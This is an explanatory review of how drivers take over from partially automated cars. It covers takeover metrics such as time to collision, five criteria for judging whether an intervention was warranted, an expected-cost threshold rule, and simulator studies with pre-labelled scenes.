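# Reasonable and unnecessary driver interventions in partially automated driving, and how they are measured

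## How drivers take over from partial automation and how takeovers are scored

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. The driver can brake, steer or switch the automation off at any moment. An intervention is any driver input that corrects, overrides or switches off the automation while it is driving, and a takeover is the passing of control from the automation to the driver. Some interventions prevent crashes, many do not affect safety, and a few cause harm that the automation would have avoided. These are hard to tell apart because, once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the automation would have done.

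Supervised driving systems are now common. In China, about 70 percent of new passenger cars in 2026 have come with combined steering and speed assistance, and more than 30 percent with a version that also follows a navigation route, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Tesla reports 1.74 million subscribers worldwide to its supervised system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* (October 2026). These figures don't measure how often people drive with the systems on or how often they step in.

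### Levels of automation and their limits

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Radlmayr (2020), in the Munich doctoral thesis *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, explains that the levels differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches for objects and events, who steps in when the automation cannot continue, and where the automation works. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must still watch for objects and events and notice when the automation has failed. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also does the watching, so the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when asked.

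*Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that Tesla's system remains at Level 2 even when it handles crowded city streets, while Waymo operates in mapped areas with Level 4 cars that have no human driver. In China, the first Level 3 models have only now begun driving on ordinary roads in designated areas, according to an official quoted in 唐's *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (2026).

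Every automation level below 5 works only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic situations it was built for. A system designed for motorways reaches the edge of its domain at the exit ramp. When a Level 3 car reaches such an edge, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or both. The time budget is the number of seconds the driver then has before the automation can no longer handle the situation. Level 2 cars also give warnings, but the driver cannot wait for one, because the car will not warn about a stationary lorry that its camera has missed.

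### The driver's controls

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* support page lists four inputs that switch the system off: pressing the brake pedal, moving the gear stalk upward, pressing the right scroll wheel, and steering by hand. The stalk and scroll wheel apply only to cars that have them, and the accelerator is not on the list. According to an older document, Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual*, when adaptive cruise control slowed the car on a highway interchange, the driver could tap the accelerator to override the slowdown, and cruise control stayed on. A log that records only disengagements, the moments when the automation switches off, will therefore miss corrections that leave it on.

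Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) compared the competing definitions in *When terminology hinders research*. They noted that under the international standard on human performance in automated driving, pressing a button, or steering or braking beyond a threshold, counts as a clear request to switch off the automation, but resting a hand on the wheel or a foot on the pedal does not. The threshold an engineer sets affects how many interventions a study will find and when each one begins. In real traffic, the driver's first input and the disengagement can be some time apart.

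In a few situations the controls behave unusually. Gear Live (2026) relayed a report that drivers can end Tesla's automatic collision evasion only by steering forcefully. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator reportedly has no effect, and the brake slows the car more without cancelling the manoeuvre.

According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, drivers can override the system at any time if they are "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what it is going to do. On that reading, intervening out of doubt alone is proper use of the product, even when there is no emergency and the car would have handled the situation.

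### Who starts a transition, and whether it has to happen

A takeover is one of several ways in which control can change hands. In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) classified these transitions by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. A transition is optional if the driver makes it by preference, and mandatory if a rule requires it or whoever is driving cannot continue. In this scheme, automation has only programmed rules and no preferences, so every transition it starts is mandatory, which leaves six types of transition.

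| Started by | In control afterwards | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Turning off adaptive cruise control on a highway when nothing is wrong |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Taking over after noticing a failure that came without a warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | Turning adaptive cruise control on |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Handing over during a medical emergency |
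| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | The car reaches a limit and requests a takeover |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Emergency braking when a manual driver fails to react |

The interventions that matter most at Level 2 are those in the top two rows of the table, but the distinction between them is less clear than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues call a driver's takeover mandatory when the driver "diagnoses that the automation is unable to drive", which classifies the takeover by the driver's reason, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. A driver who brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist has made a mandatory transition by that definition. If the car had in fact detected the cyclist and was about to slow down, both the driver and the automation were able to drive, which is how Lu and colleagues describe the usual optional transition.

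A takeover can be mandatory even when the automation is still able to drive. Some traffic-jam assistants are programmed to disengage once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer, even though the automation may have been driving well. Optional takeovers, meanwhile, can be unsafe. Lu and colleagues give the examples of a driver who takes control while following another car closely in a high-speed platoon, and one who has not been paying attention. In both cases the automation is more capable than the driver.

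Lu and colleagues describe the driver's attention separately from the technology. They rate the driver's monitoring from 0, for someone asleep at the wheel, to 1, for someone fully aware of the traffic. Two people in identical Level 2 cars can therefore be in different driving states, one supervising and the other looking at a phone, although the same requirements apply to both.

### Measuring how well a driver takes over

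The term "intervention quality" conflates whether the driver had good reason to intervene with how well the driver carried out the intervention. A well-executed intervention is prompt, leaves enough margin and avoids abrupt movements of the car. Nearly all the standard measures concern execution.

Takeover time is the most common measure of a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles on Level 3 automation (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), defines it as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take that input to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way. Others end the interval earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. The term has also changed meaning. Maggi and colleagues found that Gold and colleagues,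 in their influential 2013 experiment, used "take-over time" for the time the car's warning gave the driver, not the time the driver used.

Takeover times vary widely. In the largest meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues draw on, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Traffic alone can affect takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responders, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for some others. Liang and colleagues found that the budgets researchers recommend left about 6 seconds beyond the average measured takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

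When a driver intervenes without being asked to, response time can't be measured from a takeover request, so a researcher must choose another starting point, such as the moment the hazard became visible. Somebody has to decide when that was, and if there was no hazard, no such moment exists.

Time to collision, or TTC, measures the safety margin instead. It is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed:

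TTC = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Time to collision (TTC) applies only while the gap is closing. Researchers usually report the minimum TTC, the lowest value during the episode. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 40 metres behind another that holds a steady 20 metres per second, so the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the TTC is 4 seconds. If driver A begins to brake one second later, when the gap is 30 metres, and slows at a constant 4 metres per second squared, the TTC is 3 seconds when braking begins and then rises, so the minimum is 3 seconds. Driver B waits two seconds, until the gap is 20 metres, and has to brake harder, at 6 metres per second squared. B's minimum TTC is 2 seconds, so although neither driver crashes, A keeps the larger margin.

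Peak deceleration, the hardest braking during the episode, also differs between these two drivers, at 4 for A and 6 for B. Maximum lateral acceleration, the sideways equivalent, measures how sharply a driver swerved. In a steady curve, lateral acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius, so a car at 30 metres per second on a path with a 300-metre radius undergoes 3 metres per second squared. High values in either direction bring the car closer to the limit of its tyres' grip, and hard braking also leaves less room for the vehicle behind.

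These measures can conflict. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum TTC as a mark of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected in 2018 that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may erode their trust in the automation. The same year, Radlmayr and colleagues proposed a take-over performance score that combines several measures into a single number. Any such score requires someone to decide how much weight to give each measure, such as how to weigh harsh braking against an extra second of margin.

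Liang and colleagues counted 38 different indicators of takeover outcomes, found no generally accepted criterion among them, and warned that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions. They call for a composite score that combines objective measures, such as minimum time to collision (TTC), with drivers' own ratings of workload and comfort. The weights would follow either the design goal or participants' preferences, so two teams with different goals could follow this advice and still score the same takeover differently.

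Takeover scores also depend on the traffic situation, not just the driver. Radlmayr pooled two simulator experiments and fitted statistical models that separate the effect of the situation from stable differences between drivers. The situation strongly affected takeover performance throughout. Drivers differed markedly in takeover time and braking, but hardly at all in time to collision (TTC) or lateral acceleration. A poor minimum TTC may therefore reflect the scenario more than the driver.

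### Why a good score does not justify the takeover

Driver A would get the same scores, a minimum TTC of 3 seconds and a peak deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, whether or not the takeover prevented a crash, because the scores only measure what happened after A took over. The automation may have detected the slower car and been about to brake half a second after A did, at 5 metres per second squared, which would have given a minimum TTC of 2.5 seconds. In that case, the takeover added a little margin but prevented no crash. Or the automation may not have detected the car and would have hit it at a closing speed of 36 km/h.

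In the second story, driver B brakes late and hard and scores worse than A on both measures, but prevents a crash. A smooth, fast takeover that was unnecessary can therefore score better than a clumsy one that may have saved a life.

Scores based on minimum time-to-collision (TTC) and peak deceleration are probably also biased in favor of unnecessary takeovers. A driver who takes over unnecessarily on an empty road has plenty of time, brakes gently if at all, and never comes near another car. Interventions that avert crashes tend to happen when the safety margin is already small. If a fleet's drivers began to intervene more often in harmless situations, their average minimum TTC and peak deceleration would improve, and a manager might conclude from this that they had become better at supervising the automation. Judging whether an intervention was needed, reasonable or harmful requires different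 criteria, which must account for what the automation would have done and what the driver could know.

### The case against request-based experiments

Most of the evidence on how drivers carry out takeovers comes from a single experimental design. A participant does something else while a simulated car drives itself, and a takeover request sounds 5 to 7 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) argues that this bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Of 129 takeover studies published up to the end of 2018, 96 percent used a simulator, and 93 percent of the reported takeover times followed a request.

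To give 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle at 120 km/h, a car must recognise it from 233 metres away. De Winter and colleagues doubt that production cars will do this reliably, and they ask why a car that could would not simply brake. They accept that the objection is weaker for roadworks and motorway exits, which a car can locate well ahead using a digital map, but in those cases the car could just as well give 20 seconds' notice or more.

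In a set of 159,840 disengagements in test vehicles, people started three-quarters and the automation started the rest. De Winter and colleagues take this to mean that safety drivers step in before the automation has recognised a problem. The count does not establish this, since a cautious safety driver will also step in where the automation would have coped. It does show that takeovers without a request are common, although simulator research has mostly studied requested takeovers. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, the automation failed to detect the hazard and issued no takeover request.

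The sessions are also short, with a median of 36 minutes, and often include several takeovers, so participants have little chance to grow drowsy and good reason to expect the next alarm. De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using this design because it is convenient. Giving drivers 5 to 7 seconds to take over makes the manoeuvre exciting but manageable, and produces response times that are easy to analyse statistically. They include themselves in the criticism, having run such studies for years.

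De Winter and colleagues published objections from reviewers and other colleagues, along with their replies. One objection was that future cars will issue takeover requests more often as the technology improves. They replied that drivers cannot rely on these requests unless the car always issues them when needed, and that a car able to do so could probably drive itself entirely. Another objection was that it is useful to know how much time people need to take over. De Winter and colleagues agreed that the studies had produced knowledge, but found it odd that so few tested time budgets above 15 seconds and that hardly any examined takeovers that drivers start themselves.

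This criticism now applies less to Level 3 than to Level 2. Level 3 cars are on public roads, and their drivers may be reading when a takeover request sounds, so the experiments test a realistic situation for them. The experiments fit Level 2 much less well, because a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and often has to act without a request. They also always present an obstacle that the automation cannot handle, whereas a driver supervising a real car may be unsure whether a takeover is needed. The experiments can therefore rank drivers by how well they respond, but they give drivers no occasion to intervene unnecessarily.

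## Criteria for judging whether an intervention was warranted

At least five criteria for a warranted intervention are in use, and they can give different results for the same intervention. In a hypothetical example, a partially automated car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 48 metres behind another car going at the same speed. The car ahead starts to brake at a steady 4 metres per second squared. Two seconds later, it has slowed to 22 metres per second and the gap has shrunk to 40 metres. The automation has not yet slowed the car when the driver brakes.

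These facts fit two situations that look the same from the driver's seat. In the first, the automation has detected the braking car and would have braked at 6 metres per second squared, half a second after the driver did. Even if the car ahead braked to a standstill, the automated car would have stopped about 10 metres behind it. In the second, the automation has not detected the car ahead, and the automated car would have hit it 2.9 seconds later at a closing speed of about 70 km/h.

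### Five verdicts on one case

The most intuitive criterion is the counterfactual one, which compares the outcome with what would have happened had the driver not intervened. By this criterion, a driver's braking for a car ahead was unnecessary if the automation was about to brake, and needed if the automation had failed to detect the car. Analysts must also state which harms count. If only a collision counts, late and hard braking by the automation is a success, but an analyst concerned about a lorry following behind may disagree. The judgment also depends on what the driver would have done instead. If the driver could have waited another half second and still stopped in time, braking was not yet necessary, even if the automation had failed to detect the car.

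The design-domain criterion depends on the situation, regardless of the outcome. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study from Porsche and the University of Catania, calls a driver's takeover mandatory if the system's design requires it in that situation, and voluntary if the driver chooses to take over inside the operational design domain. A car braking ahead is ordinary in motorway traffic, so the driver's braking was voluntary in both stories. Under Lu and colleagues' scheme, it would be mandatory if the driver had diagnosed a failure.

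This criterion suits Level 3 better than Level 2. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rules for Level 2 systems, treats only higher-level systems as able to manage every situation reasonably expected in their design domain. A Level 2 system instead has "system boundaries", limits set by the manufacturer within which the system is designed to assist. Even within them, under the regulation, the system may fail to recognise some conditions, and the driver is expected to compensate. A Level 2 car can therefore miss a braking vehicle well inside its boundaries, and a driver who prevents the crash has still made a "voluntary" intervention. In April 2026 regulators were reviewing amendments to clarify how a system detects its boundaries and to let it withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

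A physical danger threshold is easier to apply because a sensor log contains all the data required, but choosing the measure is a problem. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, time to collision (TTC) is 5 seconds. Another common measure is the deceleration rate to avoid a collision, which *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) defines as the constant braking the following car would need if the car ahead kept its current speed. It equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, here 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8 metres per second squared, which is very light braking. But the car ahead is slowing down. Modified TTC takes this into account, as does the deceleration the following car would need to stop behind the car ahead if that car braked to a standstill.

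| Measure | When the driver brakes | One second later, had nobody braked |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Modified TTC | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Braking needed if the car ahead holds its speed | 0.8 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Braking needed if the car ahead stops | 4.5 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |

Judged by TTC, the driver braked very early. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, finds no consensus on which TTC values signal danger, except for very low ones, and notes that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. The last row of the table suggests otherwise. UNECE defines a "risk of imminent collision" as the point where braking below 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent a collision, and the driver acted only about a third of a second before it. Waiting for a TTC of 1.5 seconds would have delayed braking by another 1.6 seconds and required about 8.7 metres per second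 squared, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources on such measures and concluded that none is valid everywhere. Plain TTC is unreliable even for two cars in one lane if the leading car is still slowing.

Under the criterion of reasonable belief, an intervention was warranted if the driver had good grounds to act, given what they could see and what was at stake. Regulators already apply a similar standard to automation. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, a collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" would have avoided it, as *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) explains. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes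 one such simulated driver, which first lifts off the accelerator, decelerating at 0.4 metres per second squared, and then brakes at up to 7.59 metres per second squared, reaching full force in about 0.6 seconds. These models were not designed to judge interventions, but the same idea can be applied to them. The driver in the invented case had watched brake lights for two seconds, seen the gap close and felt no response from the car, so braking was equally reasonable in both stories.

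Under the preference criterion, an intervention is warranted whenever the automation was not driving as the driver wished. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) assumed that takeovers happen when the automation's behaviour does not match the driver's intentions, and predicted that people who took over more often would feel less understood by the car. The Porsche study cites recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers adjusted the car to the driver's wishes and had nothing to do with traffic. Such takeovers are useful feedback for a manufacturer that wants to tune a car to its owner. However, the criterion is a weak test of whether an intervention was warranted, because almost any deliberate input passes it and only slips, such as a knee against the steering wheel, fail.

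| Criterion | Automation was about to brake | Automation had missed the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual outcome | Unnecessary | Needed |
| Design domain | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Danger threshold | Too early on TTC, borderline on braking needed | The same |
| Reasonable belief | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Driver's preference | Warranted if the driver wanted to slow | The same |

Only the counterfactual verdict differs between the two stories, and it depends on a fact the driver could not observe. When a driver brakes on an open road because the car feels slightly too fast, the intervention is warranted by preference, but it is unnecessary by outcome and far from any danger threshold. A percentage of "unnecessary" interventions therefore means little without a stated criterion.

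### Four outcomes, misuse and disuse

Crossing what the driver did with what the automation would have done gives four possible outcomes.

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver intervened | Needed intervention, though it may come too late to prevent the harm | Unnecessary intervention, and a harmful one if it made things worse |
| Driver did not intervene | Missed intervention, and the harm follows | Sound reliance on the automation |

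A warranted intervention (the top left cell) can also cause harm. For example, a driver who swerves to avoid a slow lorry that the automation missed, and hits a motorcyclist, had reason to intervene but caused a worse crash than the one avoided. In experiments, researchers can use the same four cells to separate how well drivers detect failures from how readily they intervene.

The two kinds of error have older names in general automation research. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse", because it can lead people to monitor badly, and called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the dangerous condition was. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effects on the people who must supervise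 it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connected both errors to trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the automation's abilities, leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust, which falls short of the automation's abilities, leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See also distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the automation's capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car equally on a clear motorway and at a junction in low sun, and so may intervene too often on the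 motorway and too seldom at the junction.

Missed interventions are only loosely linked to overtrust, and unnecessary ones to distrust. Lee and See stress that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and that workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching automation on or off affect whether one leads to the other. A driver may trust the car completely and still brake early to avoid alarming a nervous passenger. Disuse also refers to a pattern of behaviour, so a single unnecessary press of the brake is not evidence of it.

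Trust calibration is also hard to measure, because a researcher has to know how capable the automation is in the situation at hand. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on calibrating trust and found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited the conclusions they could draw. All the studies took place online or in laboratories, where, unlike on the road, an experimenter can set the system's reliability. Even perfect calibration would not eliminate unnecessary interventions, because a driver who knows exactly how often the automation fails still doesn't know whether it is failing now.

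### The expected-cost rule

Reasonable belief needs some way of combining the odds with the stakes, and the usual tool is expected cost. Let p be the chance, given everything the driver can see, that the automation will fail. Let L be the cost if it fails and the driver does nothing, and r the cost that remains if it fails and the driver acts. Let h be the added cost of acting when the automation would have coped. The average cost of each choice is then:

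Acting: pr + (1 − p)h

Not acting: pL

Acting is worthwhile when its average cost is lower, which rearranges to:

p(L − r) > (1 − p)h

The left side is the harm that acting can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm it can be expected to add. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the driver should act:

p* = h ÷ (h + L − r)

Suppose a crash does 100 units of harm, the same failure does 20 if the driver brakes, and braking for nothing does 2, through discomfort and a small risk of being hit from behind. Braking prevents 80 units of harm when there is a failure, so it is warranted once the probability of failure reaches 2 ÷ (2 + 80), or about 2.4 percent. A driver who brakes at exactly that probability is acting reasonably each time, even though about 98 in 100 of the interventions will turn out to be unnecessary.

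When drivers suspect a 5 percent chance of failure, braking is clearly better than not acting. In 1,000 such episodes, the automation fails 50 times. Drivers who never act lose 50 × 100 = 5,000 units. Drivers who always brake lose 50 × 20 units in the failures and 950 × 2 in the other episodes, for a total of 2,900, even though 95 percent of their braking was unnecessary.

Now suppose the driver swerves into an occupied lane, and doing so needlessly causes 20 units of harm. The threshold rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20 percent. With a 5 percent suspicion, always swerving causes 20,000 units of harm per 1,000 episodes, four times as much as doing nothing. The same doubt about the automation can therefore justify braking but not swerving, so the two interventions need to be judged separately.

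The threshold also rises when acting would achieve little. If the driver notices the danger so late that braking cuts the loss only from 100 to 95, then L − r is 5 and the threshold is 29 percent. The preference criterion fits into the rule through h, because a driver who would have liked to slow down anyway loses nothing by braking. However, drivers may count only their own losses. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) models how the disturbance from one voluntary takeover passes down a line of following cars, whose drivers had no say in it.

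Versions of this reasoning are well established. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation includes how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) applies a related decision analysis to whether the car or the driver should be driving, and when the car should warn the driver.

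### An objection from medicine

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the same rule to medicine in 1975, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. A doctor who cannot test further should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = L − r = 80 and H = h = 2, the threshold is again 2.4 percent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. In driving, L should be the loss from a crash if p is the chance of a crash, but the average loss across all failures, including those that end harmlessly, if p is the chance that the automation fails.

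Doctors have not embraced the rule, partly because its thresholds look implausible compared with what they do in practice. In the standard example, tuberculosis, one estimate put the benefit of treating a sick patient at about 36 times the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold is therefore a 2.7 percent probability of disease, and most people treated near it do not have tuberculosis. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, object that this builds overtreatment into the model and can hardly be rational. When researchers took doctors' regret into account, the threshold rose to between 20 and 60 percent.

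The objection holds against careless versions of the rule. The ratio of 36 covers illness and death but leaves out the money and clinic time that needless treatment uses up, and if those matter they belong in H. A needless brake on a busy motorway may also do more than 2 units of harm once the drivers behind are counted. But when waiting risks a crash and braking does little harm, most interventions should turn out to be unnecessary, so that alone is no argument against the rule. Regret can also favour intervening. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale note that the threshold falls for people who would regret a missed benefit more than a needless harm, and many drivers would surely regret a crash more than a jolt.

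### The missing counterfactual

An analyst can place an episode in a single cell of the four-cell table from observation only when the driver does not intervene, because the log then records whether the automation coped or failed. When the driver intervenes, the analyst knows that the episode belongs in the top row but not which column it belongs in. Engineers can simulate what the automation would have done, but the reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

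Episodes without an intervention can't by themselves show how the automation would have performed in the episodes where drivers intervened. Suppose the automation copes with 999 of every 1,000 braking cars that drivers leave to it. Its failure rate could have been far higher in the episodes where drivers stepped in, because drivers step in when something looks wrong. It could also have been lower, if nervous drivers mostly step in when the car is doing well. A calm ending after the driver brakes doesn't show whether the intervention was needed, because the episode can end that way whether or not the automation would have coped.

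By waiting, the driver can learn more about what would happen without an intervention, but has less distance left in which to stop. By the time the automation's failure is certain, the driver may be unable to do much about it. In the invented case, waiting until 2.5 seconds after the car ahead began to brake raises the deceleration needed to stop behind it from 4.5 to 5.3 metres per second squared. The required deceleration is 6.4 at 3 seconds and 8.1 at 3.5 seconds.

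The simple rule also ignores the option of waiting, because it compares acting now with never acting. Suppose the driver can wait half a second and then brake if the car still hasn't. If the car fails to brake, waiting leads to a loss of 25, compared with 20 for braking at once. Acting now therefore reduces the loss by only 5, and the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29 percent. A moment later, when further delay would raise the loss from 20 to 60, the threshold is under 5 percent. Waiting briefly can thus be the better choice while there is plenty of room, provided that the driver is attentive enough to use the time.

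### Why responsibility favours early action

A Level 2 driver stays responsible for the car throughout, so they are not a neutral judge of these odds. UNECE's regulation binds manufacturers, and drivers' duties come from national traffic law instead. But the regulation assumes throughout that someone is ready to prevent harm. Its introduction identifies overreliance as a safety risk but does not warn about drivers who intervene too often.

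This makes the driver's incentives lopsided. A driver who fails to act before a crash may face prosecution, a lawsuit and lasting guilt, while one who brakes gently without need will at most irritate a passenger. In the rule, responsibility raises L and leaves h almost unchanged. If it doubles L to 200, the braking threshold falls from 2.4 to 1.1 percent. The duty therefore favours early braking, especially where the gap behind is large. It does not excuse every early action, because a driver who swerves into another car is responsible for that too, and h rises along with L.

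### Whether drivers can know the odds

The obvious objection to the rule is that drivers don't know p, the probability of failure. No driver calculates it in the two seconds after brake lights appear, and trying to would be dangerous.

The rule is usually defended as a standard for judging decisions, not a description of how people make them. *How do physicians decide to treat* makes the same point about medicine, where doctors often weigh likelihood, benefit and harm by intuition and the threshold model formalizes that weighing. The model in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* is closer to a description of the driver's actual decision. In that model, evidence builds up from the difference between how the car follows the vehicle ahead and how the driver would, and the driver takes over once the evidence reaches a personal limit. A driver with a well-placed limit could act much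 as the rule recommends without thinking about probabilities. But the model also allows a driver to take over merely because the car's style is unfamiliar, and under the rule that intervention would be unreasonable if it had a real downside.

A rough estimate of the chance of failure can be enough to decide correctly whether to intervene. If braking is warranted above a 2.4 percent chance of failure, a driver who estimates 10 percent when the true chance is 5 percent is still right to brake. But the threshold for swerving is 20 percent, and a twofold error can easily change whether a swerve is warranted.

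People can weigh the odds fairly well when given them. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had 315 people rate the gains and losses from different choices on a scale from −10 to 10. They then showed 54 others a simulated automated drive in which the system announced its accuracy (60, 90 or 99 percent) and recommended an action, such as avoiding a possible collision or carrying on. Participants chose by pressing a key. With no time limit, their choices gained on average 15.4 percent less than the best available strategy. Another 54 people made the same choices under time limits, with the accuracy fixed at 90 percent. Their shortfall was 24.4 percent with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4 percent with 1.5 seconds and 48.8 percent with half a second. Under time pressure, they relied more on simple habits, either following the recommendation or taking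 the safer option.

Which choice is "best" depends on the ratings. In the collision task, avoiding a real collision scored 5.57 and failing to avoid it −3.96, a difference of 9.53. When there was no danger, carrying on scored 2.77 and avoiding anyway 0.25, a difference of 2.52. With these averages, the rule gives a threshold of about 21 percent. If a system that is right nine times in ten recommends carrying on, the chance of a collision is roughly 10 percent, so avoidance is scored as a mistake. Under the braking example's threshold of 2.4 percent, it would be correct. Some of the seemingly irrational caution in the experiment may therefore come from people who value safety more than the average rating implies.

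Drivers of real cars aren't told how accurate the system is, so they have to learn it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that the range of situations a driver has met matters more for this than the distance covered. In a study they describe, 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, and their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had read about but never met on the road. Experience can therefore lead drivers to underestimate p for rare failures.

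Even when a driver is perceptive, the chance that a suspicion is right depends on how common failures are. Suppose the automation fails in 1 of every 1,000 braking episodes, and a driver suspects 95 percent of the failures but also 2 percent of the episodes the automation would handle. In 100,000 episodes, the driver has 95 correct suspicions and 1,998 false ones, so a suspicion is right about 4.5 percent of the time. That is above the 2.4 percent threshold for braking, so the driver should brake. If engineers make failures ten times rarer and the driver stays just as alert, a suspicion is right less than half a percent of the time. Braking is then no longer worthwhile if the consequences of each kind of error stay the same, even though the driver can't see any difference from behind the wheel.

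## Experiments that fix the right answer in advance

In a simulator, researchers decide what the automation will do, so they know what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They can label each traffic scene in advance as requiring a takeover or not, show the scenes to participants without the labels, and count correct and mistaken decisions. Unlike the request-based experiments, this design lets drivers take over when they don't need to.

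### Scenes with labels

Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, in *Should I take over?* (2019), used the design to test whether the kind of information found in an owner's manual helps drivers judge when to take over. In a driving simulator, 28 people watched videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. They pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they thought the car could not handle a situation and they would have taken over on a real road. One group had received a description of the system's functions and limits, and the other had received nothing. The researchers had used the same description to label each video beforehand.

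The description did not appear to help people decide correctly or to change their understanding of the car enough to matter. Boelhouwer and colleagues concluded that manuals may not be enough and that drivers may need in-car support suited to their situation. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) likewise describes mixed results on whether knowing a system's limitations changes how much drivers trust and rely on it.

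With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The scoring is also odd for the uninformed group, because the labels came from a description they had never seen. If a scene was dangerous only because of a hidden weakness in the car's sensors, these participants could judge it correctly only by luck.

A follow-up study, *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020), reports the number of errors of each type. In it, 38 people drove a simulated Level 2 car. Half read a brochure about the automation for ten minutes. The other half had a digital tutor, which explained each function by voice and with images on the windscreen, reminded them of the relevant limits as a scene approached, and commented on their decision afterwards. The tutor never told them whether to take over.

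The first session had ten scenes, five of which required the automation to be off. A second session without the tutor followed after a short break, and 22 of the participants returned two weeks later for a third. These later sessions had eight scenes each, four of which required the automation to be off. This time, the simulated car crashed if a participant left the automation on in a scene it could not handle.

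| Session and group | Needed takeovers missed | Unnecessary takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| First, brochure | 27 of 95 (28%) | 37 of 94 (39%) |
| First, tutor | 13 of 95 (14%) | 33 of 95 (35%) |
| Third, brochure | 6 of 44 (14%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Third, tutor | 2 of 44 (5%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |

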